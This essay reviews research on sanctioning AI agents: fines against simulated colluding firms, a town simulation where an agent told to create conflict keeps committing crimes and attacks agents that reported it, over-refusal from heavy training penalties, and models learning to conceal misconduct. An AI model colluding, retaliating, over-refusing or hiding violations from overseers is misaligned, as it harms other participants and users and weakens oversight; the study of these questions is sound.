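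The ratings may also overstate the improvement. They depend on how far each firm specialises and how concentrated each market is, the same two measures the program used to detect collusion. Two firms that each made small, equal amounts of both products could keep prices high and still receive a rating of 0. Average total profits fell by 16% under the ladder, which fits with less collusion, but the fines may account for part of the fall.

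Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues chose the schedule after trying several candidates, but they report results only for the final version, with no comparison to a flat fine or a harsher schedule. At the first level of fines, a firm keeps 65% of its profit, so colluding in that round pays only if it raises profit by more than 54% (1/0.65 ≈ 1.54). If collusion usually raised profit by less than that, a flat 35% fine might have worked as well as the full schedule.

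### An agent with instructions to create conflict

Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, found that sanctions did not stop the agent that received nearly all of them. They simulated a town of ten agents, all running on the same version of xAI's Grok. The agents could work, talk and vote, but also punch, intimidate or steal from each other and set fire to buildings.

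The researchers compared sanctions with blocking, using software called CoordX that records agents' actions and can refuse forbidden ones. Two of them designed CoordX's underlying protocol, and all three designed the system of rules that does the blocking, so they had an interest in blocking performing better than sanctions. To limit its effect, they registered their hypotheses in advance and published their data and code.

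Crimes such as intimidation earned the offender Influence, a score that determined its pay for work. An offender gained 80 for an intimidation but lost 210 if another agent reported it and the report was proven. Offenders could carry on as before. The table shows the number of crimes in Study 2, which had five runs of three simulated days per condition.

| Condition | Crimes by the agent Anchor | Crimes by the other nine agents | Total |
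|---|---|---|---|
| No sanctions | 152 | 39 | 191 |
| Sanctions, proof from witnesses | 249 | 18 | 267 |
| Sanctions, proof from a signed record | 251 | 9 | 260 |
| Blocking | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Total crime rose under sanctions because one agent, Anchor, committed more crimes, while crime by the other nine agents fell. Anchor's profile contained an instruction to "manufacture productive conflict," including through physical confrontations. Anchor also attacked agents that had reported it. Across all offenders, there were 28 crimes against reporters after reports proven by witnesses and 33 after reports proven by the record. Even if none of these crimes would otherwise have happened, they would explain less than half of the rise in total crime.

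The rise could also be due to chance, because crime varied widely between runs with the same rules. When proof came from the record, for example, one run had 2 crimes and another had 123. Sanctions were rare, since agents had to walk to the police station to report a crime. The 267 crimes in the witness condition led to only 17 proven reports, and the 260 in the other condition led to 11.

With so few sanctions, any deterrence of the other nine agents probably came from the announced threat. Each agent's instructions truthfully described the enforcement, and in the signed-record condition they stated that every reported crime would be proven. The drop from 39 crimes to 18 and 9 is consistent with general deterrence, but five runs per condition are too few to rule out chance.

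Study 3 let agents report crimes from anywhere. Signed records proved 36 of 39 reports, while witnesses proved 21 of 50. The agent Anchor committed 233 of the 272 crimes and received 54 of the 57 sanctions. The other nine agents committed 11 crimes with signed records and 28 without them. When a sanctioned agent committed another crime, it did so within one simulated hour half the time. Only eight sanctions were not followed by another crime by the same agent, and seven of those sanctions came in the last two hours of a run. Study 3 had no group without sanctions, so it cannot show whether sanctions reduced crime overall.

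The sanction may have been too small. Agents reported about a third of crimes, so the expected sanction for an intimidation was about 69 with certain proof (0.33 × 210) and 34 with proof from witnesses, both below the gain of 80. By Bentham's rule, the sanction would have had to exceed about 240 with certain proof, or 500 with witnesses, to make intimidation unprofitable.

However, a heavier sanction might not have stopped Anchor either. In a version of Study 2 where Influence had no effect on pay, crime was not clearly lower, so the reward does not seem to have been the main cause. Hyland-Wood and colleagues report that Anchor, in its reasoning, treated being reported as more conflict rather than as a penalty. An agent instructed to seek conflict may take a sanction as a sign of success. The experiment could not test this because the size of the sanction never changed.

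Blocking prevented every crime but did not reform Anchor, which made 36 of the 37 blocked attempts in Study 2. Some independent evidence supports preventing violations instead of punishing them. Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite a simulated marketplace of 18 agents in which a mediator that guaranteed both sides of each trade worked better than costly sanctions.

### Punishment between language models

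Other experiments let agents punish each other. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) had four copies of a model play a public goods game for ten rounds. In each round, every player received 20 tokens, and each token put into the common fund paid 0.4 tokens to every player. In one version, players could then spend one token to take three from another player.

In the human experiments that Teo used for comparison, punishment raised average contributions in the last round from 3.0 tokens to 15.2. In all six sizes of the model Qwen 2.5 that Teo tested, punishment reduced the last contribution by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens.

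One likely reason is that the models often punished the wrong players. At three of the six model sizes, players who contributed more received more punishment, which makes cooperation less attractive. At two of those three sizes, this happened even in the first round, when there were no earlier punishments to avenge. The largest model punished low contributors more, as people usually do, but its contributions did not rise either.

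The models also adjusted little to earlier rounds. In games without punishment, people typically contribute less as the rounds pass, but the models' contributions stayed level or rose. An agent that hardly changes its play after a loss is difficult to deter, even with well-targeted punishments.

The comparison with people is not entirely fair, because people had much more room to improve. They contributed only 3 tokens in the last round without punishment, while the models still contributed between 8 and 16. Teo's program also recorded a zero whenever it couldn't read a punishment decision, so the models may have tried to punish more often than the data show. The cost and size of each punishment were fixed, so the experiment didn't test the effect of severity.

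All the models also came from one family and were small by 2026 standards. The firms in Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' experiment ran on more recent models and did change their behavior after warnings and fines. Hyland-Wood and colleagues mention a 2024 experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which costly punishment helped agents based on one model keep cooperating.

### Experiments that vary the size of the penalty

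In *Law in Silico*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied the severity of punishment, but their subjects were simulated people. They created 10,000 profiles with details such as age, income, religion and drug use, and asked a language model what each person would do when tempted to commit a crime. In one scene, the person wants an expensive handbag in a shop window and can steal it, borrow money or walk away. The researchers described the likely punishment at six levels, from no legal consequences to more than seven years in prison.

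Simulated crime fell as the punishment became heavier. At the fourth of the six levels, which for theft meant one to two years in prison and a large fine, nobody stole the handbag. The same happened in the other two scenes, a bar fight and an offer of money for sex.

These results measure how a language model expects a person to respond to a threat of punishment, not how the model itself responds to one. The instructions told the model to act as "a character simulation system" and choose the person's most likely behaviour. A model could predict that a threat would deter someone else without being deterred itself, just as a driver can expect fines to slow other people down and still speed.

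The simulation is also weak evidence about people. Real thefts continue in countries where thieves risk a year in prison, and the evidence Nagin reviews suggests that longer sentences add little deterrence. The model's predictions may partly reflect stereotypes. In a version without a description of punishment, every simulated thief in one of the four countries used drugs.

*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) comes closer to testing severity for the agents themselves. An agent handles a purchasing request and chooses between vendors. Most of the experiments use four levels of enforcement, which are no fine and the three levels in the table. The agent reads the size of the fine and a description of its likelihood, but not the probability the researchers assign to that description.

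| Fine | Likelihood in the agent's instructions | Assumed probability | Expected fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,400 | "unlikely but possible" | 20% | $480 |
| $4,800 | "possible" | 50% | $2,400 |
| $7,200 | "likely" | 80% | $5,760 |

Severity and certainty rise together in this design. The amount triples from the smallest fine to the largest and the assumed probability quadruples, so the expected fine becomes 12 times as large. If agents complied more at the higher levels, either change could be the cause.

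Researchers could separate the effect of a fine's size from that of its likelihood by raising the fine from $2,400 to $7,200 while keeping the likelihood at "possible." They could also compare severity with certainty by holding the expected fine constant, as Friesen did, but they would have to state the probabilities as numbers, because a model might not treat "possible" as 50%.

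## Choosing a sanction system for artificial agents

The owner of a platform for AI agents has options that a legislator lacks, such as making a forbidden action impossible in software or changing a fine overnight. But an agent may not remember a penalty, and its operator can replace the agent within seconds. Because of these differences, some of the evidence on people needs to be tested again on agents, though some applies directly.

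### Blocking an action or sanctioning it

A city can keep cars off a road by closing it or by fining drivers who use it. Blocking works even on agents that ignore penalties, as it did on Anchor, the agent instructed to create conflict in Hyland-Wood and colleagues' simulation. A sanction leaves the action possible, so an agent can still break the rule when it has a good reason.

Sanctions can also include exceptions. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (Yan, Nardin and colleagues, 2024) extends a programming language for writing such rules. In its example, the agent Alice has three seconds to complete a task and owes a fine if she fails, unless she is in an emergency. Someone still has to judge what counts as an emergency, but can do so afterwards, when more facts are known, whereas a block requires that judgement in advance.

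Suppose agents attempt an action 100 times. Ten attempts are justified and bring a benefit of 50 each, and the other 90 are harmful. Blocking the action prevents all the harm but loses the total benefit of 500. A sanction that deters 80 of the harmful attempts and none of the justified ones preserves that benefit but leaves 10 harmful acts. Blocking is therefore better if each harmful act does more than 50 of damage.

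Blocking works well for acts such as deleting a company's backups, where one violation can do lasting damage and a program can detect the act before it happens. It works much less well for a rule against misleading customers, because a filter strict enough to stop every misleading sentence would also stop many honest ones. For vague rules like this, a platform can review what agents did and sanction the clear violations. It can also block an action by default and let a person approve exceptions, if the requests are few enough for someone to read.

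Rules can also be wrong. *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz, 2018) describes an imaginary 10 km road with a speed limit of 15 km/h and a fine of €10,000. The road's designer wants every car to finish the trip within 35 minutes, but at 15 km/h it takes 40. Raising the limit to 20 km/h would solve the problem, and so would cutting the fine to €5, because more drivers would then break the limit. Raising the limit seems better, since with a token fine, drivers who obey the rule would arrive later than those who ignore it. But if the designer had made speeding impossible, every car would have been late until someone corrected the limit.

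### Which findings about people carry over

Findings about incentives and errors should apply to any agent that responds to payoffs. For example, the arguments about marginal deterrence and about false positives driving away honest participants do not depend on anger or a sense of justice.

Agents may differ in whether they respond to payoffs. The simulated firms in Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' experiment changed their production after warnings and fines, while Anchor carried on after dozens of sanctions. Before relying on fines, a platform can test whether an agent responds to them by running it on the same tasks with different penalties and counting its violations.

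Findings about guilt, resentment and distrust in people need separate evidence before they are applied to artificial agents. Students in Fehr and Rockenbach's game returned less money when a greedy investor threatened them with a fine. A language model might react the same way because it learned from human writing, or it might just compare the fine with what it would gain by keeping the money. Its successor could react differently, so a test of one model is weak evidence about the next.

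The evidence on certainty and severity may apply only partly to artificial agents. In Teodorescu and colleagues' experiments, frequent small fines worked better than rare large ones because people learned the odds from a few experiences. An agent that remembers nothing between tasks and reads about the penalty in its instructions is more like a participant who was told the odds. Severity might therefore matter more for such agents than for drivers, but nobody has shown this by varying severity and certainty separately.

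Most agents also have human operators, who remember penalties and have reputations to protect. When a penalty affects the operator, the evidence on how people conceal violations, resent unfair treatment and leave risky activities applies directly.

### A workable range for a fine

Suppose agents do paid tasks on a platform. An agent that follows the rules gains a surplus of 3 per task, and one that cheats gains a further 5. The platform detects half of all violations and wrongly sanctions 2% of compliant tasks. The two bounds from economic theory require a fine of at least 5/(0.5 − 0.02), or about 10.4, so that cheating is no more profitable than complying, and at most 3/0.02, or 150, so that compliant agents stay on the platform.

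A ban that makes an agent lose 500 is far above this range. A compliant agent would expect to lose 10 per task through mistaken bans (0.02 × 500), more than three times its surplus, so it would leave. A fine of 20 would also deter cheating and would cost a compliant agent only 0.4 per task.

Better detection widens the range. The table keeps the gain from cheating at 5 and the surplus at 3.

| Violations detected | Compliant tasks wrongly sanctioned | Lowest fine that makes honesty pay | Highest fine that compliant agents accept |
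|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | 167 | 150 |
| 10% | 2% | 62.5 | 150 |
| 50% | 2% | 10.4 | 150 |
| 90% | 2% | 5.7 | 150 |
| 50% | 0.5% | 10.1 | 600 |

Catching more violations lowers the minimum workable fine, and making fewer false accusations raises the maximum. At a detection rate of 5%, no fine works. With a false-positive rate of 0.5%, compliant agents would accept even the ban worth 500, although a much smaller fine would still deter cheating.

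These figures assume that an agent can avoid the cost of a ban by staying off the platform. That holds for a forfeited deposit or exclusion from other platforms, but not for future earnings on the same platform, which an agent also gives up by leaving. With a 2% error rate, a compliant agent completes 50 tasks on average before a mistaken permanent ban, and those tasks are worth 150 in total. If a ban costs only future earnings, compliant agents have no reason to leave, but mistaken bans would still remove about half of them after 34 tasks (0.98³⁴ ≈ 0.50).

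### Agents without memory

An agent that retains nothing between tasks cannot learn from past penalties. *Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) addresses this problem in a protocol for agents that jointly maintain a knowledge base, somewhat like Wikipedia's editors. Sanctions escalate from warnings to rate limits, loss of privileges, and finally a ban. The system enforces the restrictions itself, so they work whether or not the agent knows about them. Agents and operators can look up the rules and an agent's current status.

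For agents without memory, this ladder works by incapacitation. An agent limited to ten contributions a day can do less damage than one that makes a thousand, even if its behaviour never improves. The ladder can also deter attentive operators and agents that read their status before acting. The system has to keep the record that Ostrom's graduated sanctions depend on, because an agent may not remember its earlier violations.

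Johnson also distinguishes broken agents from hostile ones. Random errors, such as duplicate submissions, suggest a fault, while errors that consistently favour bad content suggest manipulation. The protocol quarantines a broken agent by reducing its voting weight and moving its work to a low-priority queue, without counting the errors towards a ban. If nobody repairs the agent in time, the normal sanctions apply. This spares operators a severe penalty for a software bug, but a hostile agent could make its errors look random to get the milder treatment.

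Johnson simulated the protocol with 100 agents, but no run triggered a graduated sanction, so the simulation doesn't show whether graduated sanctions work. Johnson reports that 3.3% of honest and broken agents received serious sanctions by mistake under moderate conditions, but the figure is the same with sanctions switched off, so it cannot measure the real error rate of graduated sanctions.

### Cheap identities and who pays

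An operator can escape a sanction by replacing the agent. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, give the example of a developer who changes 1% of the parameters of a sanctioned "Model A" and deploys the result as "Model A.1". No agreed standard defines when a changed model becomes a new one.

The cost of a new identity therefore limits how severe a sanction can be in practice. In the example above, the fine had to be at least 10.4 to deter cheating. If a new account costs 2, an operator fined 100 can abandon the account and lose only 2, so cheating is still profitable. The platform could make newcomers earn 1 less per task for their first 20 tasks. Replacing an account would then cost 22, enough to deter cheating, but every honest newcomer would also lose 20.

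Johnson's protocol uses a probation of this kind. New agents have the lowest voting weight and cannot review others' work. But an attacker can create thousands of agents almost for free, and their combined votes may outweigh those of established members. Johnson therefore recommends registration costs for operators and limits on how quickly anyone can create identities.

Sanctions differ in whom they reach. Idowu and colleagues describe three types:

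- Reward penalties lower an agent's score, or its reward if it is still learning.
- Capability sanctions take away tools, shared memory or communication channels.
- Participation sanctions move an agent to a restricted market, suspend it for a time or ban it permanently.

Capability sanctions resemble Bentham's idea of taking away a trust that someone has abused. An agent that misuses a payment tool can lose the tool and still answer questions, which preserves more of its value than a ban does. Participation sanctions can be temporary. Idowu and colleagues note that the World Bank barred two contractors for collusion and other misconduct, one for two years and the other for four and a half.

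A penalty on an account is easy to impose but also easy to escape. Penalizing the model behind the account makes escape harder, but thousands of accounts may run on the same model, and most of their operators may have done nothing wrong. Withdrawing the model would punish all of these operators, although it may be justified if the fault is dangerous and every copy of the model shares it.

Operators and developers can pay fines, remember them and change their systems. But Idowu and colleagues warn that such penalties may be unfair when harmful behaviour emerges from many agents interacting and no organisation programmed it. It can also be very hard to tell which agent, or which part of its training, caused the behaviour.

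A fine on the operator can still reduce harm in such cases, because the operator chooses which model to use, what tools to give it and how closely to watch it. But a heavy fine gives the operator a reason to hide incidents, so a platform that fines operators needs something like aviation's protected incident reporting. If operators can do nothing to prevent the harm, fines will mainly drive them away.

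### A deployed scheme that punishes simultaneous faults

A deposit solves much of the identity problem, because the authority already holds the money when the violation happens. The blockchain Ethereum requires operators to deposit at least 32 ether, its currency, for each validator, a program that votes on which transactions to add to a shared record. If a validator signs two contradictory votes, the network automatically takes part of the deposit and removes the validator, which is called slashing. Validators are much simpler than AI agents, but the scheme shows how an authority can adjust severity by formula.

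A slashed validator first loses 1/4,096 of its balance, or about 0.008 ETH on a deposit of 32 ETH. It then waits 36 days to leave and loses about 0.05 ETH for the votes it misses, according to Figment's *Beyond the Basics*. A "correlation penalty" follows after 18 days, based on how much other stake the network has slashed in the 18 days before and after the offence. The validator loses a fraction of its balance equal to three times that stake's share of the network total, up to the entire balance.

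| Share of all stake slashed in the period | Correlation penalty | Loss on a 32 ETH deposit |
|---|---|---|
| One validator among about 1.07 million | Almost 0% | 0.00009 ETH |
| 1% | 3% | 0.96 ETH |
| 5% | 15% | 4.8 ETH |
| One third or more | 100% | 32 ETH |

An isolated offence therefore costs about 0.06 ETH in total, or 0.2% of the deposit. Such offences are often accidents, as when an operator runs the same validator on two computers. Many offences at once are more likely to be an attack, and they do far more damage. An attacker needs at least a third of all stake to make the network confirm two contradictory histories, and at that level the penalty takes the whole deposit. The penalty thus rises with the danger, and nobody has to judge the offender's intentions.

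Ethereum has recently made the penalty for isolated faults much milder. Rated's *Slashing on Ethereum* lists an initial loss of 0.25 ETH in the network's first version, then 0.5 and 1 ETH after two upgrades. The Electra upgrade cut it to about 0.008 ETH. The same upgrade raised the maximum balance of a validator from 32 ETH to 2,048 so that large operators could combine their validators into fewer, larger ones. At the old rate of 1/32, a validator with 2,048 ETH would have lost 64 ETH for one mistake. Chorus One's *Ethereum’s Pectra Upgrade* explains that it now loses 0.5 ETH. The old rate would have discouraged operators from combining their validators.

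The correlation penalty can still ruin operators who broke the rules by accident. If 20% of validators run the same software and a bug makes them all sign contradictory votes, each loses 60% of its balance. AI agents are especially prone to shared faults because many run on the same model. A similar penalty for agents would give operators a reason to use different models, but it would also fall hardest on honest operators whose popular model turned out to have a flaw.

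A cap can limit this damage. *EIP-7716* (dapplion, Wahrstätter and colleagues, 2024) proposed a related penalty for Ethereum validators that go offline. The penalty rises when more stake than usual is offline, but only up to a fixed maximum.

### Adjusting fines to observed behaviour

Ethereum's formula is fixed until the network adopts an upgrade. In *Runtime Revision of Sanctions in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, Dell'Anna and colleagues (2020) instead let a program change the fines while the system was running. They simulated cars on a ring road with a speed limit and a minimum distance between cars. The fine for breaking either rule could be 0, 1, 2 or 3. Some drivers were willing to pay up to 2 to break a rule, others up to 1, and the rest nothing.

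The program tried to keep trips short and prevent cars from coming to a halt. It worked in a loop:

1. It recorded how often drivers broke each rule and whether traffic met the two goals.
2. It estimated whether the goals were more likely to be met when drivers obeyed a rule or when they broke it.
3. It raised the fine if obedience helped, and looked for a fine that would allow more violations if obedience hurt.
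4. It repeated these steps until the goals were met often enough.

The program could choose among 16 combinations of fines for each of two traffic conditions, which gave 256 possible settings. In the hardest of 12 experiments, only three settings were good enough. The best of six search methods, which also estimated how much violation rates needed to change, found one of the three after an average of 12 changes, compared with 52 for the worst method.

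Dell'Anna and colleagues state that a random search would have had to try 98.8% of the settings in that experiment, which overstates the advantage of their methods. If three of 256 settings work, a random search finds one after 64 attempts on average, or about 25% of the settings. Their best method is still about five times as fast as random search, but their worst is only slightly better.

Full compliance was not always the best outcome. In a simpler version with one rule, reported in *Runtime Revision of Norms and Sanctions based on Agent Preferences* (2019), Dell'Anna and colleagues tested a speed limit of 3 metres per second (about 11 km/h) on mostly cautious drivers. Only 10 of 256 settings met the goals. All 10 allowed some violations when there was no obstacle on the road, and when there was an obstacle in light traffic, between 9% and 17% of drivers had to break the limit for the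 goals to be met. The highest fine would have stopped every violation and therefore missed the goals. But the problem was a bad rule, and a better limit might have worked with full compliance. Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues later used observed behaviour to revise the rules themselves in *Data-Driven Revision of Conditional Norms in Multi-Agent Systems*.

The traffic program had advantages that a real platform would lack. It detected every violation and had data on what each type of driver would pay to break a rule, and the drivers' preferences never changed. A higher fine could not make drivers hide violations or lead honest ones to leave. A platform could still use the same loop if it also measured those harms, for example by counting departures and successful appeals. It should block acts so dangerous that a few violations would be a disaster, rather than experiment with sanctions for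 them.

### Penalties in training

A fine gives an agent a reason to behave differently without changing the agent itself, whereas a penalty in training adjusts the model to make the penalised behaviour less likely. The agent may then avoid that behaviour even when nobody is threatening a penalty. But a badly chosen penalty can also instil a lasting habit, which is harder to reverse than a mistaken fine.

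Idowu and colleagues describe a simulation by Chica and colleagues (2024) in which simple pricing programs learned to keep prices high without communicating. When the researchers added a penalty for charging more than the market average, collusion fell sharply as the penalty grew, and it almost disappeared at the highest levels. In a real market, the same penalty would also penalize a seller whose prices were high because its costs were high. Idowu and colleagues warn that aggressive penalties can make agents avoid useful cooperation as well as collusion.

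Chatbots have a similar problem called over-refusal, in which they refuse harmless requests. Suppose a model earns 1 point for answering a harmless request, loses P points for answering a harmful one and earns nothing for refusing. It gains on average by answering only if the chance that the request is harmful is below 1/(1 + P). It should therefore refuse when that chance exceeds 10% if the penalty is 9 points, or 1% if the penalty is 99. If 1,000 requests each have a 2% chance of being harmful, the heavier penalty leads the model to refuse about 980 harmless requests to stop about 20 harmful ones.

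A penalty 99 times as large as the reward for a harmless answer is worthwhile if a harmful answer does 99 times as much damage as a harmless one does good. Applying the same penalty to minor violations is a mistake. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a training method that scales the penalty to the seriousness of the violation and rewards safe answers for being helpful. A model can then earn a reward for giving general safety information instead of refusing.

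Too little difference between penalties encourages guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that many tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for both a wrong answer and "I don't know." A model with a 10% chance of being right therefore gains by guessing. As in Beccaria's argument, admitting ignorance and stating a falsehood carry the same penalty, so nothing discourages the worse act.

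Kalai and colleagues propose deducting points for wrong answers and telling the model how many. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 3, guessing raises the expected score only when the model's confidence is above 75%, since 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 3 = 0. A deduction of 9 points raises this threshold to 90%. A very large deduction would lead the model not to answer even when it is almost certainly right, so the best penalty depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

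Penalising visible signs of misconduct can also teach a model to conceal the misconduct instead of stopping it. Rewarding honest admission separately can reduce this danger. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), Joglekar and colleagues trained a version of GPT-5 to follow its answer with a report on whether it had complied with its instructions. They scored the report only for honesty. As with aviation's protected reports, admitting a violation brought no penalty, because it did not lower the model's reward for the answer. In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model usually admitted what it had done. But a model can confess only to violations it recognises, and confessing does not undo the harm they cause.
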